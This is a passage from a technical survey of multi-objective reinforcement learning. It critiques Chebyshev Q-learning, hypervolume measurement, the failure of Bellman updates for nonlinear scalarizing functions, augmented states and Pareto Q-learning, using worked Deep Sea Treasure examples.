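A switch set to 0 forces the occupancy to zero, and a switch set to 1 imposes no limit because the occupancies add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. At most one action per state can then have a positive occupancy. With these constraints, the Chebyshev program returns the best deterministic stationary policy, but the switches make it a mixed-integer program, which can take exponentially longer to solve.

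The worst case does not always arise. Delgrange and colleagues solved their own mixed-integer program with the commercial solver Gurobi to compute fronts for 13 benchmark problems. Some had tens of thousands of states, and many had more than $10^{10{,}000}$ deterministic stationary policies. To allow policies with limited memory, they treated each combination of state and memory content as a new state, which enlarged the problem but did not otherwise change the method.

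All of these programs need the transition probabilities in advance, which a learning agent does not have. Qiu and colleagues developed learning algorithms that work only for randomized policies, and they left efficient algorithms for deterministic policies as an open question.

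## Chebyshev Q-learning (from 2013)

Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé (2013), in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a version of Q-learning that chooses actions by their Chebyshev scores and needs no transition probabilities. They claimed that, compared with the weighted sum, this method would find Pareto optimal policies whatever the shape of the front, spread those policies out better, and depend less on the weights.

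The agent keeps a table with a separate estimate $Q_i(s,a)$ for every state, action and objective. At each step, it does the following:

1. It gives every action in the current state $s$ a Chebyshev score, using the estimates in place of a finished result:
$$SQ(s,a) = \max_i \, w_i \,|Q_i(s,a) - z_i|$$
2. It takes the action with the lowest score, or a random action with probability $\varepsilon$.
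3. It receives a reward vector $\mathbf{r}$ and arrives in a new state $s'$.
4. It scores the actions in $s'$ in the same way and notes the one with the lowest score, $a'$.
5. It corrects the estimate for each objective separately, always using that same action $a'$:
$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a)\right]$$

The agent continually updates each $z_i$ to the best value it has seen so far on objective $i$, plus a constant $\tau$. Using a weighted sum instead only requires changing the score and picking the action with the highest score.

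For example, suppose the weights are 0.9 on time and 0.1 on treasure, and the utopia point is (3, 128). The submarine has just made a move that took one step and brought no treasure. In the new cell, moving down has estimates of (−4, 20) and moving right has (−8, 60). Their scores are

$$\text{down: } \max(0.9 \times 7,\; 0.1 \times 108) = 10.8 \qquad \text{right: } \max(0.9 \times 11,\; 0.1 \times 68) = 9.9$$

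Moving right has the lower score, so the agent uses that move's estimates. If the old estimate for the last move was (−10, 50), then with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ it becomes (−9.82, 50.4). If the agent had taken the better next value for each objective separately, it would have combined the 4 steps of one route with the 60 units of treasure from the other, which no single route offers.

### A utopia point that moves

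Whenever the utopia point moves, the agent's objective changes with it.

Suppose the weight on time is 0.7, $\tau$ is 4, and the submarine has found nothing richer than the treasure of 16. Ignoring discounting, the utopia point is (3, 20). The nearest treasure scores 5.7 and the treasure of 16 scores 8.4, so the nearest is better. Then the submarine finds the treasure of 124, and the utopia point moves to (3, 128). The nearest treasure now scores 38.1 and the treasure of 16 scores 33.6, so the treasure of 16 is now better, although neither trip has changed.

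The utopia point stops moving once the agent has seen the best value of every objective. In a large task, this may happen only late in training, or never.

It's also unclear which values count as "seen". In the 2013 paper, the agent records the best value so far for each objective. A companion paper, *Hypervolume-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, 2013), instead takes the best values among the solutions in the current Pareto set. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the treasure of 124 is worth 18.6 from the start but 124 from the cell next to it, so the utopia point for treasure could be 22.6 or 128, depending on which values count.

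Moving reference points are common in optimisation. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (Felten, Talbi and Danoy, 2023) describes a general scheme that adapts both the weights and the reference points during the search. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) fixes the utopia point at a constant above 1 and rescales each return to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest returns seen so far. This keeps the units comparable, but the objective can still change during training. If the lowest return is 0, a treasure of 16 counts as 1 while it is the largest found, but as about 0.13 after the agent finds the treasure of 124.

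### Measuring a set of policies

Researchers who train one agent per weight get a set of policies, and they usually compare such sets by their hypervolume. With two objectives, they pick a reference point worse than all the results of interest. Each result and the reference point form opposite corners of a rectangle, and the hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlap once. With three objectives, it is a volume. Adding a dominated result doesn't change the hypervolume, but adding a new Pareto optimal result increases it if that result beats the reference point on every objective.

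Van Moffaert and colleagues used (−25, 0) as the reference point for Deep Sea Treasure. The nearest treasure, (−1, 1), covers an area of 24 × 1 = 24, and the farthest, (−19, 124), covers 6 × 124 = 744. These areas overlap by 6, so the two treasures together cover 762. All ten treasures cover 1,155.

The richer treasures account for most of the hypervolume. Removing the five nearest treasures lowers it only from 1,155 to 1,130, so a method can miss half of the front and still get 98% of the maximum, even though a user who is short of time might want those five.

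In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise another problem with hypervolume. Their agents take the user's weights as input and should return a good policy for any weights. An agent that comes close to the front only some of the time can still have a high hypervolume, so hypervolume does not show how far a user can rely on any one policy the agent returns. The paper therefore also reports the proportion of an agent's policies that are non-dominated.

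### The 2013 experiments

Van Moffaert and colleagues tested the weighted sum and the Chebyshev function on two tasks, with 50 trials of 500 iterations each. They set both the learning rate and the exploration rate to 0.1 and the discount factor to 0.9. After a parameter sweep, they chose $\tau = 4$ for Deep Sea Treasure and $\tau = 1$ for the other task, though they found the exact value mattered little.

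The other task was a three-objective version of Mountain Car, in which a car's engine is too weak to drive it straight out of a valley, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The objectives are to minimise the time, the number of accelerations and the number of reversals. The car has 500 steps to escape, and the known front contains 470 policies.

| Task and measure | Weighted sum | Chebyshev |
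|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure, optimal policies found (of 10) | 2 | 8 |
| Deep Sea Treasure, average hypervolume (of 1,155) | 762 | 938.29 |
| Mountain Car, non-dominated policies found | 25 | 38 |
| Mountain Car, average hypervolume | 15.7 million | 23.0 million |

The differences in hypervolume were statistically significant on both tasks. Mountain Car had 64 weight settings. For Deep Sea Treasure, the paper reports 10 settings in one place and 11 in another, but steps of 0.1 from 0 to 1 make 11. The companion paper reports the same experiments with some different figures. It lists 15 policies instead of 25 for the weighted sum on Mountain Car, and one table lists a hypervolume of 959.26 for the Chebyshev function on Deep Sea Treasure.

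The two Chebyshev figures for Deep Sea Treasure can't both describe a typical trial. Any eight optimal policies that include the richest treasure, 124, have a hypervolume of at least 977. Without it, the other nine policies together reach only 855. An average of 938.29 means many trials ended with fewer than eight policies or without the richest treasure.

Mountain Car is weaker evidence about non-convex fronts, because most of the weighted-sum agents never got out of the valley. A weighted sum cannot select points in a non-convex part of the front, but that doesn't explain why an agent would fail to escape. The discount factor may have contributed. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty 100 steps away counts for about 0.00003, so a car that needs that long to escape gains almost nothing by escaping. The Chebyshev agents had the same discount factor but usually escaped. Van Moffaert and colleagues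 call them more robust but do not explain why. Both methods failed at some settings with a weight below 0.2 on time.

### One weight, several policies

The weighted-sum agents in Deep Sea Treasure did what the theory predicts. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the farthest trip is worth 18.61 in treasure and costs 8.65 in time. If $w$ is the weight on treasure, the two end points score

$$\text{nearest: } 2w - 1 \qquad \text{farthest: } 18.61w - 8.65(1-w)$$

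These are equal at $w \approx 0.30$, compared with 0.128 without discounting. The weights 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 should therefore select the nearest treasure, and the other seven should select the farthest. Van Moffaert and colleagues found the same split.

The Chebyshev agents did not follow their weights in this way. The companion paper lists how many different optimal policies each weight produced. The last column of the table below gives the treasure with the best Chebyshev score from the start state, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and the utopia point 4 units beyond the ideal point.

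| Weight on time | Treasure found by the weighted sum | Number of policies found with Chebyshev | Treasure with the best Chebyshev score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 124 | 8 | 124 |
| 0.1 | 124 | 7 | 124 |
| 0.2 | 124 | 6 | 124 |
| 0.3 | 124 | 6 | 124 |
| 0.4 | 124 | 6 | 124 |
| 0.5 | 124 | 7 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 124 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

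If every agent had found the best policy for its weight, the eleven weights would have produced five treasures. They produced eight, so at least three came from agents that had not found the best policy. With the utopia point for treasure at 128, the mismatch is worse, because ten of the eleven weights should have led to the treasure of 124. The clearest case is the first row, where time has no weight. The score there depends only on treasure, so the agent should always fetch the richest one, but this setting produced eight different policies.

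The researchers switched off exploration when they tested what an agent had learned, so the variety must have come from changes in the agent's preferred actions between tests.

Van Moffaert and colleagues present this as a strength. With weights of 0.4 on time and 0.6 on treasure, the weighted sum always fetched the treasure of 124, while the Chebyshev agent found six different treasures. They argue that nobody can keep retraining a robot in the field with new weights, so it would help if one setting gave it several good policies to choose from.

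But the agent has only one table, which gives only one policy at a time. Someone would have to save the earlier policies before further learning overwrote them. A user who set the weights to express a preference also couldn't be sure of getting the matching policy. If variety is the aim, an algorithm designed to collect different policies would be more dependable.

The claim that the weights matter less also conflicts with the companion paper, which calls scalarization methods "very biased to the actual weights used". In that paper, the hypervolume for a single Chebyshev weight ranges from 24 to 1,145. Both descriptions are partly true, since most weights produced a wide range of policies but those most favourable to time produced very few.

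The Chebyshev agents fetched the treasure of 24 in only 0.001% of cases. Van Moffaert and colleagues attributed this to the coarse steps between weights, but a finer grid would not have helped, because the treasure of 16 dominates the treasure of 24 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Their explanation would be a good one without discounting, since only a narrow range of weights then selects the treasure of 24.

### A guarantee without a proof

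The 2013 paper states that convergence is guaranteed as long as the agent samples every state and action often enough. This is true of ordinary Q-learning and of the weighted sum, which amounts to a single reward. The paper gives no proof for nonlinear scores, and the usual proof does not apply because the Chebyshev score of the total reward is not the sum of the scores at each step.

Two of the three researchers soon withdrew the claim. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (2014), Van Moffaert and Nowé wrote that the Chebyshev function "lacks theoretical guarantees" in reinforcement learning. They cited Perny and Weng's 2010 work on compromise solutions, published three years before the first Chebyshev Q-learning paper.

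Van Moffaert and Nowé still thought the method worked acceptably in practice. In a new run on Deep Sea Treasure with ten evenly spaced weights, it reached a hypervolume of 957, against 768 for the weighted sum. The weighted sum again found only the two end points. Their hypervolume is 762, or 768 if their overlap is counted twice. Van Moffaert and Nowé said more experiments were needed to show whether the Chebyshev function performed as well elsewhere.

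The same paper introduced Pareto Q-learning, which stores a set of non-dominated vectors for each action instead of a single vector. It needs no weights, and in this experiment it found all ten treasures.

### A comparison in 2025

MORL-Baselines, a software library of multi-objective algorithms, includes the 2013 framework, so Chebyshev Q-learning is now easy to try. The library's defaults match the original learning and exploration rates of 0.1 and discount factor of 0.9, but its default scalarizing function is a weighted sum.

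Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, used this library to compare the two scores with Pareto Q-learning. Their first task was the original, non-convex Deep Sea Treasure. They used eleven weights in steps of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9, $\tau = 4$ and 400,000 training steps, and averaged the results over ten trials. The exploration rate started at 1, so every action was random at first, and fell gradually to 0.1.

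They measured discounted returns, with a reference point of −50 for time and 0 for treasure. Besides the hypervolume, they reported the number of policies, the sparsity and the inverted generational distance. Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring results, so low sparsity means denser coverage. The inverted generational distance measures how far the points of the true front are from the results found, so lower is better.

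| Indicator | Weighted sum | Chebyshev | Pareto Q-learning | All ten treasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 777.66 | 779.28 | 801.82 | 801.84 |
| Policies found | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Sparsity | 343.79 | 259.81 | 10.02 | 8.76 |
| Inverted generational distance | 4.123 | 3.611 | 0.137 | 0 |

The Chebyshev function beat the weighted sum, but by only one policy. The hypervolumes look close because the treasure of 124 alone accounts for 769.6, or 96% of the maximum. The other indicators show the gaps much better.

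Pareto Q-learning did even better than the table suggests. The only treasure it missed, worth 24, is not Pareto optimal at this discount factor. The other nine have a hypervolume of 801.84, so Pareto Q-learning found the whole front.

The third policy that the Chebyshev agents found usually led to the treasure of 3, and in some runs to the treasure of 2 or 74. None of these has the best score at any of the eleven weights in the calculation above. The agents therefore missed the treasures of 5, 16 and 50, which their weights should have selected, and instead found one that none of the weights should have selected.

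Shah and Jeewa also saw agents find policies during training and then lose them. They ruled out overtraining because performance fluctuated throughout and only later settled. These losses may partly explain why they counted three policies, compared with eight in the 2013 experiment. If many of the eight came from agents whose preferences were still shifting, a count made after those preferences had settled would be lower.

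The weighted sum did better on the second task, Four-Room, in which an agent moves through a grid of rooms and collects shapes of three kinds, each a separate objective. Shah and Jeewa trained agents with 64 weight settings for 800,000 steps, this time with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\tau = 6$. The weighted sum reached a hypervolume of 71.38, against 49 for the Chebyshev function. It also found more policies, 12 against 9 according to the table of results, or 14 against 11 according to the text. Pareto Q-learning could not handle the number of states and actions, and the true front is unknown, so we cannot tell how many policies both methods missed.

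Shah and Jeewa suggest that the front of Four-Room is partly convex, which would give the weighted sum more points to find. That can explain why the weighted sum did well, but not why the Chebyshev function did worse, since suitable Chebyshev weights exist for every point on any front. The Chebyshev agents must have done worse either because the 64 settings suited them poorly or because they failed to learn the best policy for each setting. They found no new policies after 400,000 steps, while the weighted-sum agents were still finding them after 600,000.

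## Why the Bellman update fails for these functions

Q-learning learns from one step at a time, by adding the reward just received to an estimate of what will follow. If a single score is to replace the rewards, the score of a whole return has to split in the same way. Write $\mathbf{r}$ for the reward collected now and $\mathbf{R}'$ for the return that follows. The scalarizing function $f$ must then satisfy

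$$f(\mathbf{r} + \gamma \mathbf{R}') = f(\mathbf{r}) + \gamma f(\mathbf{R}')$$

The Bellman update works for a weighted sum because weighting each reward and adding the results gives the same total as weighting the whole return. Once the agent has collected $\mathbf{r}$, its later actions cannot change the weighted value of $\mathbf{r}$. The continuation with the highest weighted sum is therefore also best for the whole return, and the agent can choose it without keeping track of $\mathbf{r}$.

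The Chebyshev function does not split, because it depends on which objective is furthest behind at the end. We could try dividing the utopia point into a target $\mathbf{z}'$ for the present reward and a target $\mathbf{z}''$ for the rest. Without discounting, this gives only an inequality:

$$\max_i w_i (z_i - r_i - R'_i) \;\le\; \max_i w_i (z'_i - r_i) + \max_i w_i (z''_i - R'_i)$$

The two sides are equal only when the same objective is furthest behind in both parts. Otherwise the right-hand side gives a worse score than the true one, because it doesn't account for how a good result on an objective in one part can make up for a poor one in the other. Achievement functions that take the lowest surplus have the same problem. Roijers and colleagues point out that the scores need not be additive even though the vector returns are.

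### The best action depends on the past

Suppose an agent arrives at a junction having already collected (10, 0). Going left earns a further (0, 3) and going right earns a further (2, 0). The episode ends after either choice. The environment is deterministic and rewards are not discounted. The ideal point is (12, 3), and both weights are 1.

| Action | Whole return | Score of whole return | Remaining return | Score of remaining return |
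|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (10, 3) | **2** | (0, 3) | 12 |
| Right | (12, 0) | 3 | (2, 0) | **10** |

Lower scores are better, so the agent should go left. But an agent that scores only the remaining return goes right, because it counts a shortfall of 12 on the first objective when it already has 10 of those 12. The 2013 Q-learning method has this flaw because it compares estimates of the remaining return with a utopia point meant for the whole return.

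Now add a second route to the junction, on which the agent arrives with (0, 10). The ideal point becomes (12, 13), and the whole returns score as follows:

| Collected on arrival | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (10, 3), score **10** | (12, 0), score 13 |
| (0, 10) | (0, 13), score 12 | (2, 10), score **10** |

The best action at the junction now depends on the route the agent took to get there. Subtracting the reward collected so far from the ideal point leaves (2, 13) on the first route, where the second objective is more urgent, and (12, 3) on the second route, where the first objective is more urgent.

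Always taking the first route and going left works only if the agent can choose its route. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, Vamplew and Foale (2026) describe a task in which the first reward is (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and the agent then chooses between the same two rewards. The score is the lower of the two objectives' totals, averaged over episodes (the ESR criterion). An agent that remembers the first reward can pick the other one and score 4 every time, while any policy based only on the current state averages 2.

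The problem also affects Deep Sea Treasure. Take a utopia point of (0, 125), no discounting and a weight of 0.85 on time. The best result is then the treasure of 50. Suppose the submarine knows every route exactly but rescores the treasures along the way, counting only the steps still to come:

| Position | Treasure of 50 | Treasure of 74 | Treasure of 124 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | **11.9** | 14.45 | 16.15 |
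| After seven moves right | 11.25 | **8.5** | 10.2 |
| After one more move right and three down | 11.25 | 7.65 | **6.8** |

The submarine sets out for the treasure of 50 but switches targets twice, because its choices ignore the time already used, and it ends up at the treasure of 124 after 19 steps. A Q-learning agent would learn the same route, since its estimates at the start reflect the choices it makes later. This may partly explain why agents in the 2013 and 2025 experiments often missed the treasures that their weights should have selected.

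### Adding the accrued return to the state

The usual repair is to let the agent's choice depend on its accrued return as well as its position. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) traces this "augmented state" to work by Geibel in 2006. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) describes a version of Q-learning that uses it. Vamplew and colleagues later corrected how the algorithm handles discounting. In their version, the agent keeps a running total $\mathbf{P}$ of its discounted rewards and does the following:

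1. At the start of an episode, it sets $\mathbf{P}$ to zero. Its augmented state is $(s_0, \mathbf{P}, 1)$.
2. At step $t$, it takes an action, receives the reward $\mathbf{r}$ and adds $\gamma^t \mathbf{r}$ to $\mathbf{P}$.
3. It forms the new augmented state $x' = (s', \mathbf{P}, \gamma^{t+1})$ from its new position $s'$.
4. It estimates the whole return for each action $a$ available there:
$$\mathbf{V}(a) = \mathbf{P} + \gamma^{t+1}\, \mathbf{Q}(x', a)$$
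5. It scores these vectors and notes the best action, $a^*$. It usually takes that action next, but sometimes explores.
6. It corrects its estimate for the previous augmented state $x$ and action $a$, one objective at a time:
$$\mathbf{Q}(x,a) \leftarrow \mathbf{Q}(x,a) + \alpha\left[\mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbf{Q}(x',a^*) - \mathbf{Q}(x,a)\right]$$

The full algorithm also passes part of each correction back to earlier steps of the episode, which speeds up learning.

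The important change is in step 4, where the agent applies the scalarizing function only to estimates of whole returns. The table still stores remaining returns, which add up as before. If the agent has collected (10, 0) when it reaches the junction, it compares (10, 3) with (12, 0) and goes left. If it has collected (0, 10), it is in a different augmented state, so it can learn to go right. Chance and ties can still cause errors, which the next section covers.

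Vamplew and colleagues believe they were the first to identify the need for the time step in multi-objective Q-learning. The same future reward is worth less if the agent arrives later, even if it arrives with the same accrued return. Suppose an agent has collected (4, 0) and its score is the lower of its two totals. It can earn (0, 4), or it can give up 2 of the first objective to earn 6 of the second. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best action depends on when it arrives:

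| Arrival | Whole return from (0, 4) | Whole return from (−2, 6) | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 step | (4, 3.6) | (2.2, 5.4) | (0, 4) |
| After 10 steps | (4, 1.4) | (3.3, 2.1) | (−2, 6) |

Without the time step, these two situations would share one entry in the table, and the agent might never settle on an action. Vamplew and colleagues suggest storing $\gamma^t$ instead of $t$ because it always lies between 0 and 1. But if $\gamma$ is 1, $\gamma^t$ is 1 at every step, so an agent with a deadline needs $t$ itself to determine how many steps remain.

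### When the agent can do without it

In tasks that give no reward until the episode ends, the accrued return is zero at every decision, so the remaining return is the whole return. Vamplew and colleagues credit this exception to a 2012 paper by Issabekov and Vamplew. Their own test problems have this property and use no discounting.

With discounting, an agent still needs to know how much time has passed. Suppose the utopia point is (10, 4), the weights are equal, and the agent can finish with (9, 0) or (7, 3). Without discounting, these score 4 and 3, and lower is better, so the agent should choose (7, 3). If the agent finishes late enough for discounting to halve the rewards, they score 5.5 and 6.5, so it should choose (9, 0). Deep Sea Treasure does not qualify for the exception because every step carries a time penalty.

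Vamplew and Foale also list fully deterministic environments among the cases where a policy may not need the accrued return. This holds if the agent never revisits a state, but the driver from the section on randomized policies is in the same state every day. Without randomizing, the driver can reach (1, 1) only by taking one route on the first day and the other every day after that. The ideal point is (2, 2), so this falls 1 short on each objective, while repeating either route forever falls 2 short on one of them. To reach (1, 1), the driver therefore has to remember whether the first day has passed, even though the environment is deterministic.

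Q-learning may need the accrued return to find the best policy, even if the policy itself can ignore it. When only one route leads to the junction, "go left" is a good rule, but an agent that scores only the remaining returns learns to go right.

### The price of a larger state

Augmenting the state can make a small problem very large. In Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine can enter 60 cells and has up to 1,000 steps, which gives up to 60,000 combinations of cell and accrued time. In the chain of decisions described earlier, the position after 20 decisions becomes 1,048,576 augmented states, because every sequence of choices has a different value vector. Roijers and colleagues warn that this growth can make the converted problem intractable.

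The agent also learns much more slowly. Moving right from a given cell has the same immediate effect whether the submarine has used 7 steps or 8, but a table has separate entries for the two cases, so the agent must learn each one separately. A neural network can generalize across similar accrued returns, but it can also blur the point at which the best action changes, and these changes are often sharp under the Chebyshev function.

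Vamplew and Foale identify a practical problem that earlier work had overlooked. An ordinary agent no longer needs rewards once it has finished learning, but an agent with an augmented state must keep receiving them to update its accrued return. Supplying these rewards is easy in a video game but harder for a robot that folds clothes or opens doors, because its rewards may come from thermal cameras or motion-capture equipment that exists only in the laboratory.

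They suggest training a model to predict the rewards, using the transitions and rewards recorded during learning, and then training the agent with these predictions as well. In their earlier example, the model would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), whichever reward the agent received. An agent trained on true rewards would never have held (2, 2), so it could only guess which second reward it needed, and would average 2. If the task also offered a guaranteed (3, 3), that would now be the better choice, although an agent that could see its rewards should reject it.

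### Scoring each reward separately

Applying a Chebyshev function to every reward vector and passing the results to an ordinary algorithm optimises a different objective, because the algorithm adds up the scores of individual reward vectors. The same method does optimise the right score when the scalarizing function is a weighted sum. Felten and colleagues call the general approach of combining a scalarizing function with ordinary Bellman updates a "scalarized update". Its main advantage is that it can use the many existing single-objective methods.

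Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with an episode that earns rewards of (0, 3) and then (3, 0). They use the augmented Chebyshev function, negated so that higher is better, with a reference point of (3, 3), weights of 0.5 on both objectives, and a coefficient of 0.01 on the sum. The whole return is (3, 3), which matches the reference point and scores 0. Scored separately, each reward falls 3 short on one objective and gets −1.515, for a total of −3.03.

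Comparing this episode with one that earns (1, 1) twice shows that the difference can change which policy wins:

| Rewards | Whole return | Score of whole return | Sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3), then (3, 0) | (3, 3) | **0** | −3.03 |
| (1, 1), then (1, 1) | (2, 2) | −0.51 | **−2.04** |

Scoring the rewards separately selects (2, 2), which (3, 3) strictly dominates, because it favours rewards that are balanced at every step, while the user asked only for a balanced total. The small extra term rules out dominated results when the function scores whole returns, but not when it scores rewards separately.

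Scoring each reward separately also penalizes long episodes too heavily, because it compares every step with a target meant for the whole episode. In Deep Sea Treasure with a utopia point of (0, 125) and equal weights, each move that finds no treasure adds a penalty of 62.5. The total penalty is 1,125.5 for reaching the farthest treasure and 62 for the nearest. Scoring the whole return instead gives penalties of 9.5 and 62. With separate scoring, the nearest treasure wins at every weight, so the agent finds only that one, while a weighted sum finds two.

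*AETDICE* (2026) correctly turns the score of a whole return into rewards for single steps by rewarding each action with the amount it changes the score. At the junction with an ideal point of (12, 3), the reversed Chebyshev score is −12 before the agent has collected anything and −3 when it holds (10, 0). From (10, 0), going left raises the score to −2, a reward of 1, while going right leaves it at −3, a reward of 0. The changes add up to the final score minus the starting score, and the starting score is the same for every policy. An ordinary algorithm can therefore optimise the sum.

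The agent still has to know its accrued return, because the reward for going left depends on it. *AETDICE* therefore includes both the accrued return and the time step in the state. Under ESR, this gives a standard single-reward problem in which the Bellman equation holds again, but it does not make the state any smaller.

### Keeping sets of vectors

Another approach is to keep the ordinary states and postpone the choice between trade-offs. If $\mathbf{u}$ dominates $\mathbf{v}$, then $\mathbf{r} + \gamma\mathbf{u}$ dominates $\mathbf{r} + \gamma\mathbf{v}$, so an algorithm can discard a dominated continuation without knowing what rewards the agent has already collected. It has to keep the others, because any of them might turn out to be best.

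D. J. White published a method based on this idea in 1982. For every state, it computes a set of value vectors from the sets of the states that can follow:

$$U(s) = \mathrm{ND}\left(\bigcup_a \left[\mathbf{R}(s,a) \oplus \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, U(s')\right]\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{R}(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward, $\oplus$ adds it to every vector in a set, and ND removes the dominated vectors. When there are several possible next states, the method adds up their sets by taking one vector from each set and summing them, for every possible combination.

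At the junction, the set of vectors is {(0, 3), (2, 0)}. If the agent chooses its route at the start, the set there is {(10, 3), (12, 0), (0, 13), (2, 10)}. The Chebyshev function is first applied here, and (10, 3) and (2, 10) tie for best. A user who changes the weights can rescore the same four vectors without new learning.

The agent still needs memory even with the sets. An agent that has chosen (2, 10) must remember, after collecting (0, 10), that it still wants (2, 0) and not (0, 3). Memory matters even more when outcomes are random. *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension* (Mifrani, 2023) shows that White's equations can return vectors that no deterministic policy based only on the current state and time can achieve. Its counterexample has two states, two actions and three decisions, which gives 64 such policies. A full search finds six Pareto optimal value vectors,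 but the equations return 13, including (30.0, −7.8), which none of the 64 policies achieves.

The extra vectors appear because the equations allow a different continuation for each possible next state. To follow that plan, the agent has to remember which of those states it reached, even after leaving it. Mifrani proves that White's equations are correct if policies may depend on past states. They are also correct if transitions are deterministic or the process lasts at most three time steps, including the final one, at which the agent makes no decision.

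In *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026) proved a similar principle for discounted problems that never end, with policies that may be randomized and time-dependent. A policy's value function lists its value vector from every starting state. In the set of all these policies' value functions, combining any rule for the first step with any member gives another member, and every member arises this way. This is the largest set with that property, but not the only one, since the empty set has it too. With a single reward, by contrast, only one value function satisfies the Bellman optimality equation.

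The same work also shows why it matters whether the vectors at different states belong to the same policy. In one example, the agent moves between states A and B whatever it does, and each action costs either (1, 0) or (0, 1). With $\gamma = 0.9$, always choosing the first action gives a total discounted cost of (10, 0), and always choosing the second gives (0, 10). A policy that does not remember where it started cannot achieve (10, 0) from A and (0, 10) from B. However, if the user only needs the set of achievable vectors for each starting state separately, those sets satisfy their own Bellman equation.

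### Pareto Q-learning and the growth of the sets

White's method needs the transition probabilities. Pareto Q-learning, the 2014 method that found the whole front of Deep Sea Treasure, learns similar sets from experience. Van Moffaert and Nowé first had to work out how to update these sets. Ordinary Q-learning moves one old estimate towards one new estimate, but with two sets it is unclear which vector should move towards which. The sets also keep changing, as new vectors appear and old ones become dominated.

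Their solution stores two things for each action, the average immediate reward $\bar{\mathbf{R}}(s,a)$ and the non-dominated vectors of the next state, $ND(s,a)$. When the agent needs the full set, it combines them:

$$Q_{\text{set}}(s,a) = \bar{\mathbf{R}}(s,a) \oplus \gamma\, ND(s,a)$$

It no longer has to match old vectors with new ones, because the average reward and the set can each settle separately.

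To carry out a chosen trade-off, the agent keeps track of the return it still has to earn. Suppose the target return is (10, 3) and the first action earns (10, 0). The agent subtracts that reward, leaving (0, 3), divides by $\gamma$ if there is discounting, and looks for an action whose set contains the result. This remaining target plays the same role as the accrued return in an augmented state. Without it, an agent that picked any non-dominated action at each step could end up with a dominated result.

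When transitions are random, Pareto Q-learning keeps a separate set for each possible next state and estimates how often each state occurs. Van Moffaert and Nowé tested it on a grid where 5% of moves went in a random direction, and the average results of the policies it followed came close to the Pareto front. They argue that the method converges because White's procedure does, but they give no formal proof.

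The main drawback is that the sets can become very large. If an action can lead to two states with ten vectors each, there may be 100 combinations to store, and the number can grow again at every earlier step. The sets can grow quickly even with one state, as in the driver's daily choice between (1, 0) and (0, 1). With $\gamma = 0.5$, there are 1,024 different value vectors after ten days, and none dominates another. If the driving never ends, there are infinitely many, because every number between 0 and 2 is a sum of some of the daily values 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on.

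Mandow, Pérez de la Cruz and Pozas (2020), in *Multi-Objective Dynamic Programming with Limited Precision*, found that the number of solutions is exponential or infinite in most interesting cases. They proposed running White's algorithm with limited precision, so that nearly equal vectors count as one. Rounding the driver's results to one decimal place, for instance, leaves at most 21 non-dominated vectors but introduces small errors.

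Van Moffaert and Nowé designed their method mainly for tasks that end and have finitely many Pareto optimal policies. The method stores its sets in a table, which limits it to small problems, and it failed on the Four-Room task in the 2025 comparison. If the user accepts randomized policies, an algorithm can keep far fewer vectors. Convex hull value iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan introduced in 2008, keeps only the vectors that are optimal under some weighted sum, and the agent can mix the corresponding policies afterwards. A user who wants a deterministic policy from the non-convex part of the front cannot use this method, because it discards the vectors there.

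## Errors from averaging and overestimating value vectors

An agent that tracks its accrued return still has to estimate the return that will follow each action. In Q-learning, this estimate is roughly an average of the returns that followed the action in the past. With a weighted sum, the score of the average return equals the average of the returns' scores. With a nonlinear score, the two can differ greatly, so an agent can choose the wrong action even if its averages are perfectly accurate.

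### Averages that hide bad outcomes

Suppose arm 1 of a bandit pays (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and arm 2 always pays (0.4, 0.4). With a utopia point of (1, 1) and weights of 1, the Chebyshev scores are as follows, and lower is better:

| Arm | Score of the average return | Average score of single returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.5** | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | **0.6** |

A user who cares about single outcomes (the ESR criterion) should choose arm 2, because every pull of arm 1 gives zero reward on one objective. But Q-learning stores the average, (0.5, 0.5), for arm 1 and chooses that arm. More training does not help, since it only brings the estimate closer to (0.5, 0.5).

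With the Chebyshev function, the error always favours the risky action. For any random return $\mathbf{R}$ and any objective $i$,

$$w_i\,(z_i - \mathbb{E}[R_i]) = \mathbb{E}\left[w_i\,(z_i - R_i)\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[\max_j \, w_j\,(z_j - R_j)\right]$$

This holds for every objective, including the one with the largest value on the left, so the score of the average is never worse than the average of the scores. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which says that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. The two are equal if the same objective is furthest behind in every outcome. They differ when different objectives are furthest behind in different episodes, because averaging lets a good result in one episode offset a bad result in another. Achievement functions that take the lowest surplus have the same bias.

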